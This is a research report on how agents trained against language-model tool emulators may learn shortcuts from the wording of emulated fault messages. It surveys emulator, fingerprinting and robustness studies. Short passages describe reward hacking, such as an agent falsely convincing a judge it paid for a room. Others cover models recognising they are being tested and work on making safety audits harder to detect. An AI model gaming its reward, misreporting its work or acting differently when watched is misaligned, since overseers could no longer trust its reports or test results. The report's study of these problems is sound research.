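# Shortcut learning from the style of tool faults written by language models

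## How language models stand in for tools and their failures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. The tools might search the web or charge a credit card, and they sometimes fail. Developers want agents that can recover from these failures. Many now train agents in environments where a second language model, called a tool emulator, simulates the tools and can also write their failures. Emulators are cheap and flexible, but their output has recurring patterns, such as stock phrases and unusually tidy error messages. An agent can learn to rely on those patterns instead of learning the skill its developers wanted. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that earns reward in training but fails where the pattern is missing.

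### The agent's loop

Suppose a hotel-booking agent has one tool for finding rooms and two payment tools from different companies. When a user asks for a room, the agent reads the request and the tool descriptions, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments. Software outside the model runs the tool and appends the reply to the conversation. The agent reads the longer conversation and picks its next step, repeating this loop until it writes a final answer to the user. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training such agents, formalises the loop in the same way.

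Now the payment tool fails. The agent should try again if the fault is temporary and switch to the second payment tool if the first is down for good. It can't see the payment company's servers, so it has only the text that comes back and whatever it can infer about timing. An agent that can't tell the two cases apart will either keep retrying a tool that is down for good or abandon one that would have worked on a retry.

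Reinforcement learning is a common way to train agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the agent to make the better attempts more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, the weight of an attempt is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This calculation doesn't depend on why an attempt went well, so if the agent succeeded because it noticed a quirk in the tool's replies, the algorithm reinforces that just as it would reinforce good judgment.

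### Why trainers replace real tools

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTM* that a reinforcement learning run can require millions of tool calls, while one web search service typically takes two to three seconds per query and caps users at 100 queries a minute. Many services also charge for each call, and someone has to maintain the connections as the services change. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, add concerns about safety and privacy, and note that the real world can't be reset and run again. A half-trained booking agent, for example, could charge real cards. Faults are also hard to obtain from real tools, since a service such as a payment system rarely fails on request.

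*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a language model can stand in for a tool. The model can produce each reply itself, or it can write a program that produces the replies from then on. Only a model that produces the replies itself is a tool emulator.

GTM (Generalist Tool Model) is a small model of 1.5 billion parameters that Ren and colleagues trained to emulate tools, using synthetic examples from more than 20,000 of them. When it replaced a web search service, a training step took 105 seconds on average instead of 661, and the resulting agent scored almost as well (0.417 against 0.424). This result somewhat overstates how well GTM emulates search, because during this training it was given the correct answers to the questions and only had to write search results around them. GTM did worse when it replaced a document-retrieval tool unlike anything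 in its training data. The agent's accuracy climbed to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which Ren and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors, while training on the real tool reached about 0.40. Using GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the remaining 70 did as well as using the real tool throughout.

Simia prompts an off-the-shelf model to simulate an environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini simulate a set of office applications and trained a 7-billion-parameter agent against it. The agent completed 64.7 percent of test tasks that involved two applications and 34.5 percent of those that involved three. An agent trained in the real environment completed 60.8 percent and 28.6 percent, respectively.

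Li and colleagues attribute the emulator's advantage over the real environment to its more helpful error messages. The real environment returned a fixed, terse message whenever an action failed. The emulator explained what was wrong, for instance that a meeting clashed with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted. This is a single case study, and it concerns a scheduling conflict, not a broken tool. Still, an agent trained on such helpful messages may be unprepared for terse ones. Li and colleagues also warn that simulation may introduce biases that real deployments lack.

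### One emulated call

Suppose the booking agent calls its payment tool inside a set-up like Simia's. The emulator receives a prompt containing descriptions of the available tools, the format for replies, the conversation so far, one example of a similar task done properly, and the new call. In the office version, the prompt also contains instructions to first check whether the call is valid, return a failure at once if it is not, and otherwise make up a realistic result. The emulator then writes a success flag and a sentence or so of explanation. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) emulates tools with a shorter prompt and a free 8-billion-parameter model. It includes sample errors for the emulator to follow, such as "Error: Missing required parameter 'recipient' for tool 'send email'".

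The emulator invents much of what it returns. In one of Simia's examples, the agent requests a customer's details. In its reasoning, the emulator finds no such lookup in the example conversation, so it makes up a plausible record with an email address and a date of birth. The agent sees only the record, not this reasoning.

To make the payment tool fail on purpose, a trainer would add a fault instruction to the emulator's prompt, such as "the payment service is down, so fail this call". The emulator might then write that the service is temporarily unavailable and that the caller should try again shortly. The agent receives this message as the tool's reply, but doesn't receive the instruction the emulator was following when it wrote the message.

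Simia's published prompts contain no instruction about outages. GTM's training data covers four kinds of error, all of them the caller's fault: a value of the wrong type, a missing parameter, a nonexistent parameter, and a value that makes no sense. Results from both systems therefore concern ordinary tool replies and error messages about bad calls, and are only indirect evidence about emulated outages.

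The model that emulates the tools is often used for other tasks too. In Simia, the same o4-mini also judges whether the agent succeeded at the end, so its biases can affect the agent through the reward as well as through the tool replies. In Simia's customer-service tasks, it also acts as a user simulator by playing the customer. Findings about simulated users may not hold for simulated tools.

Emulators have trouble staying consistent because a language model can answer the same call differently on two occasions. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this by putting a list of past calls and replies into the emulator's prompt. CM2, which covers more than 5,000 tools, replays a recorded reply when the tool's name and arguments match exactly, and otherwise has a model write one. Either remedy needs an exception for temporary faults, because a retry repeats the same call and must be able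 to get a different answer.

### How accurately models emulate tools

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how well language models predict what real tools do. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and recorded what each call returned and the stored data afterwards. A model had to predict both, given the tool's source code and the stored data from before the call, which is more information than an emulator like Simia's has.

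Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the resulting data exactly in 32.5 to 42.3 percent of cases. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped (39 to 43.5 percent). Accuracy fell steeply as calls changed more items. When a call changed nothing, the models were right at least 99 percent of the time. In a larger set of 1,300 calls, they were right 53 to 81 percent of the time when one item changed and 1 to 6 percent when five did.

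The scoring behind these figures is stricter than necessary for judging a training environment, because it requires an exact match. Around a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved a value such as a clock reading, which a model cannot work out from the code. One model identified all five changes in a login check but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, which would not matter to any agent. The models also date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better. But many of the errors were real, and some amount to tool faults that nobody requested.

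In one case, a call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates within a minute of each other, though their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75. Nothing in the tool's code justified either rejection. An agent in training would have received an error message that stated a nonexistent problem as fact, and would have had to find a way around it.

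Conversely, for four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions on calls with three or more changes came with an exactly correct reply. In the booking case, the emulator would report the room as paid, but its prediction of the account's state would not include the payment.

Error formats also differed between models. Where the program returned a small record with a success flag and an error field, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to return only the message, such as "Security not found". Its replies matched the program's on 15 percent of failing calls, compared with 80 to 95 percent for the other six models. There were only 20 failing calls, so the exact rates are unreliable. With reasoning switched on, Claude's match rate across all 400 calls rose from 25.5 to about 65 percent, which suggests that such a habit can depend on a model's settings as well as on the model.

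### Kinds of fault

A tool fault can be loud, returning an error, or silent, returning a plausible but wrong result. Either kind can be transient, meaning a later retry can get past it, or permanent, meaning the agent has to find another route or stop. *When Tools Fail* (2026) builds its benchmark on these two distinctions, but calls loud faults explicit and silent faults implicit. Together, the distinctions give four situations for the booking agent.

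| Fault | What the payment tool returns | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | An error now, a receipt later | Try again |
| Loud, permanent | An error every time | Use the second payment tool |
| Silent, transient | A receipt, though no money moved; a later attempt works | Check the booking, then pay again |
| Silent, permanent | A receipt every time, though no money ever moves | Check the booking, then use the second payment tool |

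In the same benchmark, agents' recovery rates were 37.15 percent lower on silent faults than on loud ones, mainly because the agents trusted the corrupted output. This result is about tool faults themselves, but it comes from testing agents, not training them.

An error message may not show whether a fault is transient or permanent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) defines the difference by the result of retrying. A retry has an even chance of success after a transient fault and always fails after a persistent one. *PALADIN* (2025) catalogues errors and pairs each with a proper response. For a generic server error, which could be either kind, the agent should retry with increasing pauses, then give up and report the problem after three or four failed attempts. After a permission error, it should stop and report the problem at once.

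### Three ways to make a fault

The simplest method is to have code insert a fixed string where the tool's reply would go. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does this with a handful of prepared messages. Its rate-limit fault, for example, always begins "HTTP 429 Too Many Requests", followed by an explanation that the provider rejected the call. The experimenter knows exactly what the agent saw and can hold everything else constant. However, the agent sees the same wording every time and could easily memorise it.

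A trainer can also replay error messages logged from real software, as *Agent-Reflex* (2026) does. The wording is then authentic, but the trainer still decides when the fault occurs and whether it goes away.

The remaining method is to have a model write a message to fit each call. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, combine this with fixed strings. When their agent makes a call in the wrong format, code returns a standard message. When the format is right but the content is wrong, a model emulating the tool is given both the failed call and the correct one, and writes an error message meant to point to the problem without giving away the answer. Human reviewers judged that 96 percent of these messages did not give it away. Both kinds of message again report errors in the agent's own calls rather than outages.

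The emulator in that system is a version of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, which the team tuned on about 2,000 examples. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the error messages in those examples. An agent that trains in the system reads errors that the emulator writes in a style learned from Claude, and none of the wording comes from an actual tool.

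## What separates a shortcut from a recovery skill

An agent that has seen only emulated errors may still have learned to recover from real ones, but its training reward can't show whether it has. Researchers encountered the same problem years earlier in simpler systems, and most of the concepts for resolving it come from that work.

### Where the idea comes from

Natural language inference tests whether a program understands sentences by having it decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers'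 sentences without the captions. It was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a collection with more varied text, the classifier was right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for guessing the most common label.

The workers' wording held clues to which kind of sentence they were writing. To contradict a caption, they often used a negation such as "nobody" or "no". For a sentence that might be true, they tended to add a purpose or a reason, and for a true one they tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example used the words "animals" and "outdoors" and added the purpose "to catch a stick". The sample errors in some emulator prompts could prime a model in the same way.

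Leading systems, which saw both sentences, benefited from these traces. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested correctly labeled 93.4 percent of the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got right, but only 72.7 percent of those it had got wrong. The problem was how often certain words and labels occurred together across the whole collection. No individual pair was wrong, since a sentence with "nobody" in it can be a valid contradiction.

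Language models leave such traces too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on sentences written by models, and classifiers that see only one sentence of each pair again beat guessing. Classifiers trained on model-written sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models may share some habits.

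*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such cases under the term "shortcuts", defined as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In one example, a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The paper also suggests that robots trained in simulation struggle in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulator. A tool emulator is a simulator that works in text, so the comparison is natural, but none of this early evidence concerns tool faults.

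### A definition for emulated faults

Two things shape a tool's reply to a failed call. One is the fault's cause and the tool's state, *c*: for example, the payment service is down for good and no money has moved. The other is style, *s*, which covers whatever could change while *c* and the facts given about it stay the same, such as tone, length, layout or choice of synonym. Timing also belongs to style when it varies independently of the cause. The reply is then *r(c, s)*. Let *h* be the conversation before the reply, *π(a | h, r)* the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and *a\** the right action given *c* and *h*. An agent uses a style shortcut when two conditions hold:

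1. Changing the style alone changes what the agent does: *π(a | h, r(c, s)) ≠ π(a | h, r(c, s′))* for some styles *s* and *s′*.
2. Style predicts the right action in training, *P_train(a\* | s) ≠ P_train(a\*)*, but not in deployment, *P_deploy(a\* | s) = P_deploy(a\*)*.

The change in behaviour must also match the correlation that held in training. For example, an agent that learned to retry after apologetic messages should retry more when an apology appears.

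Condition 1 is a failure of counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines for predictors in general. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to a factor if changing only that factor never changes its output.

Suppose transient and permanent faults are equally common, and an emulator begins its message with "Unfortunately" in 90 percent of transient faults and 10 percent of permanent ones. An agent that retries when it sees the word, and otherwise switches to the second payment tool, makes the right choice 90 percent of the time in training. If real payment services never use the word, the agent always switches and is right half the time.

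Both conditions are necessary. If odd formatting disrupts an agent at random, the agent meets only condition 1 and is merely brittle. An emulator that writes errors in distinctive wording can create condition 2 even if no agent exploits the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues call such a pattern in the data a shortcut opportunity. Showing that emulated errors have recognisable wording therefore doesn't show that agents rely on it.

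*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related effect in agents trained with GRPO. The agent had a search tool and a Python tool, and trained on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, made to look like a label from a web index. The researchers then gave the agent grade-school maths problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1 percent of problems with the tag and 0.9 percent without it. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0 percent with the tag, 84.4 without), because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. A reward based only on the final answer would therefore barely reflect the habit.

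The agent picked up this kind of habit only for search, which it had learned to use well. Code-like tags on the maths problems, where training brought little progress, had almost no such effect. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. A shortcut can therefore develop alongside a real skill, and may form more easily when the cue already suggests the action. These results support the general mechanism, but they concern tags in the user's request and the choice of tool, so they don't show whether it also operates on tool faults.

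Equal scores can also hide how much of an agent's improvement comes from a shortcut. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, trained agents to imitate recorded solutions, then renamed the actions without changing their descriptions or effects. On a set of simulated household tasks, training raised the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, from 7.5 to 30.5. With two sets of new names, the trained agent scored 10.5 and 4.5, compared with 7 and 5 for the untrained one, so nearly all of the gain depended on the old names. Larger models kept more of their scores after the renaming. The experiment tested reliance on action names and did not involve broken tools.

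### Which step the shortcut replaces

Recovery involves noticing that something went wrong, finding the cause and choosing what to do next. A shortcut can replace any of these steps, and the consequences for the booking agent depend on which one it replaces.

If every emulated fault begins with "Error:", the agent can learn to check for that word instead of checking whether the hotel room is paid for. It then misses real failures in other formats. It also misses all silent faults, such as a false receipt, because they contain no error message, and the user arrives at the hotel without a booking.

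An agent can also notice the failure but diagnose it from the style of the error message, as in the "Unfortunately" example. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent either keeps calling a service that is permanently down or gives up on one that would have worked a few seconds later. This is harder to spot from the outcome alone, because the task can still succeed after a wrong diagnosis. For example, an agent that switches to the second payment tool after a brief outage still pays for the room.

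The remaining possibility is that the agent diagnoses the fault correctly but relies on a cue to choose what to do next. Suppose the emulator suggests "an alternative payment method" only in tasks that include a working second tool. The agent could learn to look for a substitute when it reads that suggestion and to stop otherwise. After a terse real error, it would correctly conclude that the first tool is dead but then report failure, even though its list of tools includes a working alternative.

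### Overfitting, reward hacking, test awareness and leakage

Ordinary overfitting is the easiest of these to separate from a shortcut. In Geirhos and colleagues' scheme, an overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source, while a shortcut works on both and fails only when the source changes. Testing an agent on new faults from the same emulator can therefore reveal overfitting, but an agent that relies on the emulator's style will handle them well. However, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "overfitting" for agents that tie reward to observed features unrelated to how the environment works, which is much closer to what this report calls a shortcut.

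In reward hacking, the agent exploits a flaw in how the trainer scores it. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris indefinitely so that it could never lose. A booking agent would be hacking its reward if it persuaded the judge that it had paid for a room when it had not. An agent with a style shortcut does pay for the room in training, so it deserves its reward, and problems begin when the tool's replies change. Geirhos and colleagues count loopholes in the reward as shortcuts too, but the two problems need different remedies, since a better judge would stop the false claim of payment without changing the reliance on style.

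A model may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. Tidy emulated errors could trigger either this recognition or a style shortcut, so an agent whose behaviour changes with the wording might be showing either one. A style shortcut needs only a learned link between some wording and some action, even if the model doesn't recognise that the tool is simulated. Test awareness can affect behaviour unrelated to recovery, and it can appear in a model that never trained on emulated faults.

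A fault message leaks the answer when it gives away the correction that the agent was supposed to work out. This differs from a style shortcut, which depends on how the message is written. The risk of a leak is greatest when the emulator's prompt contains the right answer, as it does in the Fission-GRPO system. Zhang and colleagues forbid messages that reveal the answer, but they give "parameter status expects value OPEN" as an acceptable message, although it names the value to supply. Rewording such a message doesn't remove the leak, so an agent trained on leaky messages can pass every test of style without having learned to diagnose faults.

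### Hard cases

An agent that slows down whenever a web service returns an HTTP 429 status code is reacting to a surface feature of the reply, but the code has a public and stable meaning. *RFC 6585* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that introduced it, defines it as a sign that the user has sent too many requests in a given time. The code means the same thing in deployment as in training, so condition 2 fails and the agent's response is not a shortcut.

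The agent can still learn the code badly. The standard lets servers drop connections instead of sending a 429, so an agent that recognises rate limits only by that code will miss some. The text of the standard's sample reply ends "Try again soon", but its Retry-After field sets a wait of 3,600 seconds. An agent that had learned to retry promptly after friendly wording would retry almost an hour early.

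An emulator might add a field called "hint" to each error, with advice such as "use the other payment tool". *RFC 9457* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal), a standard format for error replies, allows services to add fields, but a client can't count on finding a particular one. A field called "type" identifies the problem, and client programs are not supposed to extract information from the free-text explanation. This separation comes close to the split between cause and style, though many services use other formats and a language model can reasonably read the explanation.

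It is sensible for an agent to follow a true hint in a tool's reply, so a test for shortcuts has to remove the hint. If the rest of the reply contains the same information, only the presentation has changed, and an agent that then goes wrong has been using a shortcut. If the hint was the only source of the information, the agent now has fewer facts to work with, and the problem in training was answer leakage.

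An agent that retries after every failure doesn't respond to style, so condition 1 doesn't hold and the agent has no style shortcut. It doesn't respond to causes either. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the output stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the right answer. A recovery skill has to pass both: the agent should act the same when only the wording changes, and differently when a brief outage becomes a permanent one. Constant retrying may still be another kind of shortcut if it was rewarded because nearly all the faults in training cleared up on their own.

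Suppose "temporarily unavailable" always meant a transient fault in training. In deployment, half of the services use it only for transient faults and the other half print it for every outage. If transient and permanent faults are equally common, a fault with this phrase is transient two times out of three. The phrase is still evidence of a transient fault, but weaker evidence than it was in training. An agent that retries a couple of times and then switches is using the phrase properly, while one that retries twenty times because the phrase was always reliable in training is relying on it too much. Condition 2 is therefore a matter of degree, and the shortcut is the excess reliance.

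### Is every use of error text a shortcut?

An agent has to act on text, and any wording can mislead, so one could conclude that all use of error messages is a shortcut. Two papers lend this view some support. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language understanding, every simple correlation between a single feature, such as a word, and the correct answer is spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the argument to some combinations of features, on the grounds that a model able to exploit single words can exploit those too. Applied to tool faults, this argument would count both obeying a 429 status code and reacting to the word "Unfortunately" as shortcuts.

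Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". In a collection of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive opinions. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The two correlations look alike in the data but have different causes, and only the one for "pizza" is likely to disappear among other reviewers. Eisenstein also shows, with a small artificial grammar, that words will correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances. A definition that counts every such correlation as spurious therefore doesn't help us decide which ones to worry about.

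In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to measure the difference. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one associated with the feature. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, since its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A model should therefore ignore the name, but it needs "not". Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

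Error messages contain both kinds of feature. "Unfortunately" is like the director's name, and "permission denied" is like "not". Replacing "permission denied" with "rate limit exceeded" changes the right action, but that action also depends on what the agent has already tried and which other tools it has. An agent should therefore use such a phrase together with this context.

Over-reliance on a necessary phrase is harder to measure than reliance on an irrelevant one. The tester has to keep the phrase and vary the circumstances, because the agent's behaviour ought to change if the phrase is swapped. The result then depends on which circumstances the tester picks. Joshi and colleagues ran two tests of whether a model wrongly treats sentences that share most of their words as agreeing. The same model got 56.2 percent of the non-agreeing pairs right in one test and 93.6 percent in the other,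 partly because the harder test also used unfamiliar grammar.

The objection is right that the text alone can't show which features are style. Veitch and colleagues say each analyst must judge this for the problem at hand, and Eisenstein also concludes that it takes knowledge of the subject. For status codes, published standards supply much of that knowledge. For a phrase like "temporarily unavailable", a trainer would need a sample of real errors from the services the agent will use and a record of which faults went away.

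## Telltale wording and tidy messages in emulated errors

An agent can exploit the style of emulated errors only if that style carries information. Researchers have rarely measured whether it does, so most of the evidence comes from longer model-written text.

### Fingerprints in ordinary answers

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. The classifier was right on 97.1 percent of the answers held back from training, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

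They then altered the answers and retrained the classifier to find out what it relied on. It was still 88.9 percent accurate with the words in random order, so word choice is a large part of what distinguishes the models. Accuracy was 91.4 percent after another model paraphrased the answers, 91.8 percent after translation into Chinese and 58.1 percent after summarising. A much simpler classifier, which weighs only single words and word pairs, scored 85.5 percent. It relied on words and phrases such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

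A model trained on another model's text can also inherit identifiable traits from it. When Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. The Fission-GRPO emulator, which learned from Claude's error messages, may well have inherited such traits from Claude.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for the source of these patterns. Given a text from one of six public models, their classifier identified the right model 85 percent of the time (chance was 16.7 percent). When they trained their own models on identical data, the classifier could still distinguish three model sizes with 55.6 percent accuracy, and models that differed only in their random seeds with 46.1 percent accuracy (chance was 33.3 percent in both cases).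 Differences in training data and design probably account for most of a fingerprint, but even nearly identical training runs produce slightly different fingerprints.

In the most recent of these studies, *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family. Their classifier identified the right model 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. They tried harder than the other studies' authors to erase the signal. Cutting the first and last words of each answer and removing its formatting, capital letters and punctuation lowered accuracy to 67 percent. When they had another model paraphrase the whole answer before this clean-up, accuracy was still 55.9 percent.

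### Why error messages should reveal less

All of these texts are much longer than a typical error message. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, used texts of 300 to 500 words and warned that shorter ones might not provide enough signal. Modarres and colleagues tested this on their paraphrased and cleaned answers. The classifier was right about 50 percent of the time with the full answer, about 22 percent with only 50 words from the beginning or middle, and about 27 percent with 50 words from the end.

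Error messages also leave the writer little freedom, because the failed call and the fault determine most of the content and the emulator's prompt often sets the format. Modarres and colleagues found that their classifier scored much lower on text written under such constraints. It scored 84.7 percent on explanations, 87.8 percent on creative writing and 95.3 percent on arguments or advice, but only 35.9 percent when the models had to rewrite a given passage and 39.4 percent when they had to combine given notes.

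However, these averages combine very different results for different models. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75 percent of its rewritten passages and all of its combined notes. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 12.5 and 15 percent, which is about chance. Some emulators may therefore leave a strong signature even in constrained text. The 50-word results also come from heavily laundered text, and nobody applies such laundering to an emulator's errors by default. When Sun and colleagues tested four smaller models, limiting answers to 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 93 percent.

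An agent in training doesn't have to work out which model wrote an error to learn a shortcut. It sees thousands of errors from the same emulator, and a single stylistic habit is enough if it correlates with the right action, as in the earlier example where "Unfortunately" usually meant a transient fault. But if an emulator describes brief and lasting outages in exactly the same way, the agent can't use its style to tell them apart, however recognizable that style is.

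### Emulated messages beside real ones

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, surveyed the error messages that real tools return. They found 3,001 messages in the source code of 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Coding agents then labelled each message.

Nearly every message describes what went wrong, but only 949, just under a third, include advice on what to do next. In half of those, the advice depends on something the server can't determine about the caller, such as whether it has a terminal. Of the 67 credential errors with advice, the advice in 62 is to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. One reads "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", which is no use to an agent that can only call tools. Of the 30 rate-limit errors with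 advice, 20 include an instruction to wait and retry, and none identifies the call to repeat. Many of these servers wrap services built for human developers, and their messages suit that audience.

An emulator receives the tool descriptions, the conversation and the failed call, so it can write an error message for the agent that explains what went wrong in terms of the agent's task. For example, Simia's emulator pointed out that a meeting clashed with a lunch break.

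Some trainers build this helpfulness into the format. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) created training environments from databases that reject rule-breaking changes. A database's own error messages can be cryptic, so their software translates each one into a record with four fields: a code, a message, the rule the agent broke and a hint. They sensibly wanted the agent to get feedback it could act on. If the booking agent tried to pay for a room it hadn't reserved, the record might contain the rule "a room must be on hold before payment" and a hint to place a hold, whereas a real payment service might return only "payment declined".

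The faults in LOGIGEN are not strictly emulated, because they come from database rules, though language models wrote those rules. They still show how tidy messages can affect training. If the diagnosis is always in one field and advice in another, training gives an agent little incentive to learn to work without them. About two thirds of the messages in Xu and Wu's survey contain no advice.

This comparison is indirect, because Xu and Wu didn't collect any emulated errors. Coding assistants may also have written some of the messages in their survey, so "real" doesn't necessarily mean "written by a person". Repetition is a more dependable difference. A program's error message is usually a fixed string with a value or two filled in, so the same fault produces nearly the same text every time. An emulator writes each message from scratch and may describe the same fault in several ways.

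### When a model writes only the failures

The strongest cue probably arises when code writes the successful replies and a model writes the failures. Suppose the booking agent's payment tool is an ordinary program that returns a compact receipt, and the trainer has a model write a message whenever the payment should fail. The agent can then learn to recognize failures by any sign that a model wrote the reply, such as a complete sentence with polite advice, without understanding the message.

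This contrast should be easier to detect than the fingerprints above, because the agent only has to separate two kinds of text. A simple classifier by McGovern and colleagues sorted essays by people, ChatGPT and Claude with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.88 and 0.94 for the three kinds of author. Program output and model-written prose probably differ more than essays by different authors do.

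The contrast can reveal even silent faults. A false receipt written by a model may differ from the program's receipts in its spacing, field order or suspiciously neat booking number. The agent could learn to distrust such receipts without checking the booking, and its trainer would conclude that it had learned to detect the hardest kind of fault. In deployment, the same code usually produces both true and false receipts, so the agent could not tell them apart by their style.

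Having the model write some of the successes only partly solves this. If 10 percent of calls fail and the model writes all of the failures and half of the successes, only 18 percent of model-written replies are failures (10 out of 55). But a reply from the program still always means the call succeeded, so the agent can safely skip its checks whenever it recognises one.

Some existing systems are more exposed to this shortcut than others. In Simia, one emulator writes every reply, so authorship doesn't separate errors from successes, though the errors may still differ in tone. Fission-GRPO mixes fixed strings with model-written errors, so an agent can tell what kind of mistake it made from which of the two it receives. CM2 falls back on a model when it has no matching recording, so an agent that strays from the expected path will see more model-written text. If that text looks different from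 the recordings, the agent could treat it as a sign that it has strayed.

### Making simulated tools look real

Research on safety testing offers the closest evidence on whether models can recognise simulated tool output. In an audit with Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model invents a scenario for the model being tested, called the target. The auditor plays the user and emulates the tools by writing the reply to every tool call. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make these audits harder to recognise, because a target's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results.

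Their main method, critique refinement, spends extra computation on everything the auditor writes:

1. The auditor drafts its next contribution, such as a tool result.
2. A second copy of the target criticises the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. The copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

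In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at each turn and put each through two rounds of criticism. A knockout then selected which of the four results the target would see.

Ahlqvist and colleagues gave a copy of the target model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the audit ranks higher, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would produce about 50 percent. Across 149 test scenarios, critique refinement raised the win rate from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 14 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are large relative gains, but Opus 4.8 still ranked the real transcript higher 93 percent of the time.

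With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, sixteen rounds of criticism on a single draft raised the win rate from 9 to 34 percent, while choosing the best of up to eight uncriticised drafts barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain that each criticism can remove a specific flaw, whereas extra drafts are just more samples from the same model. An emulator asked for several versions of an error message would probably repeat the same habits in each.

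The more realistic audits also strayed further from what they were supposed to test. With GPT-5.5 as the target, a judge's rating of how well the auditor followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, making an emulated outage more believable could turn it into a different fault from the one the trainer requested.

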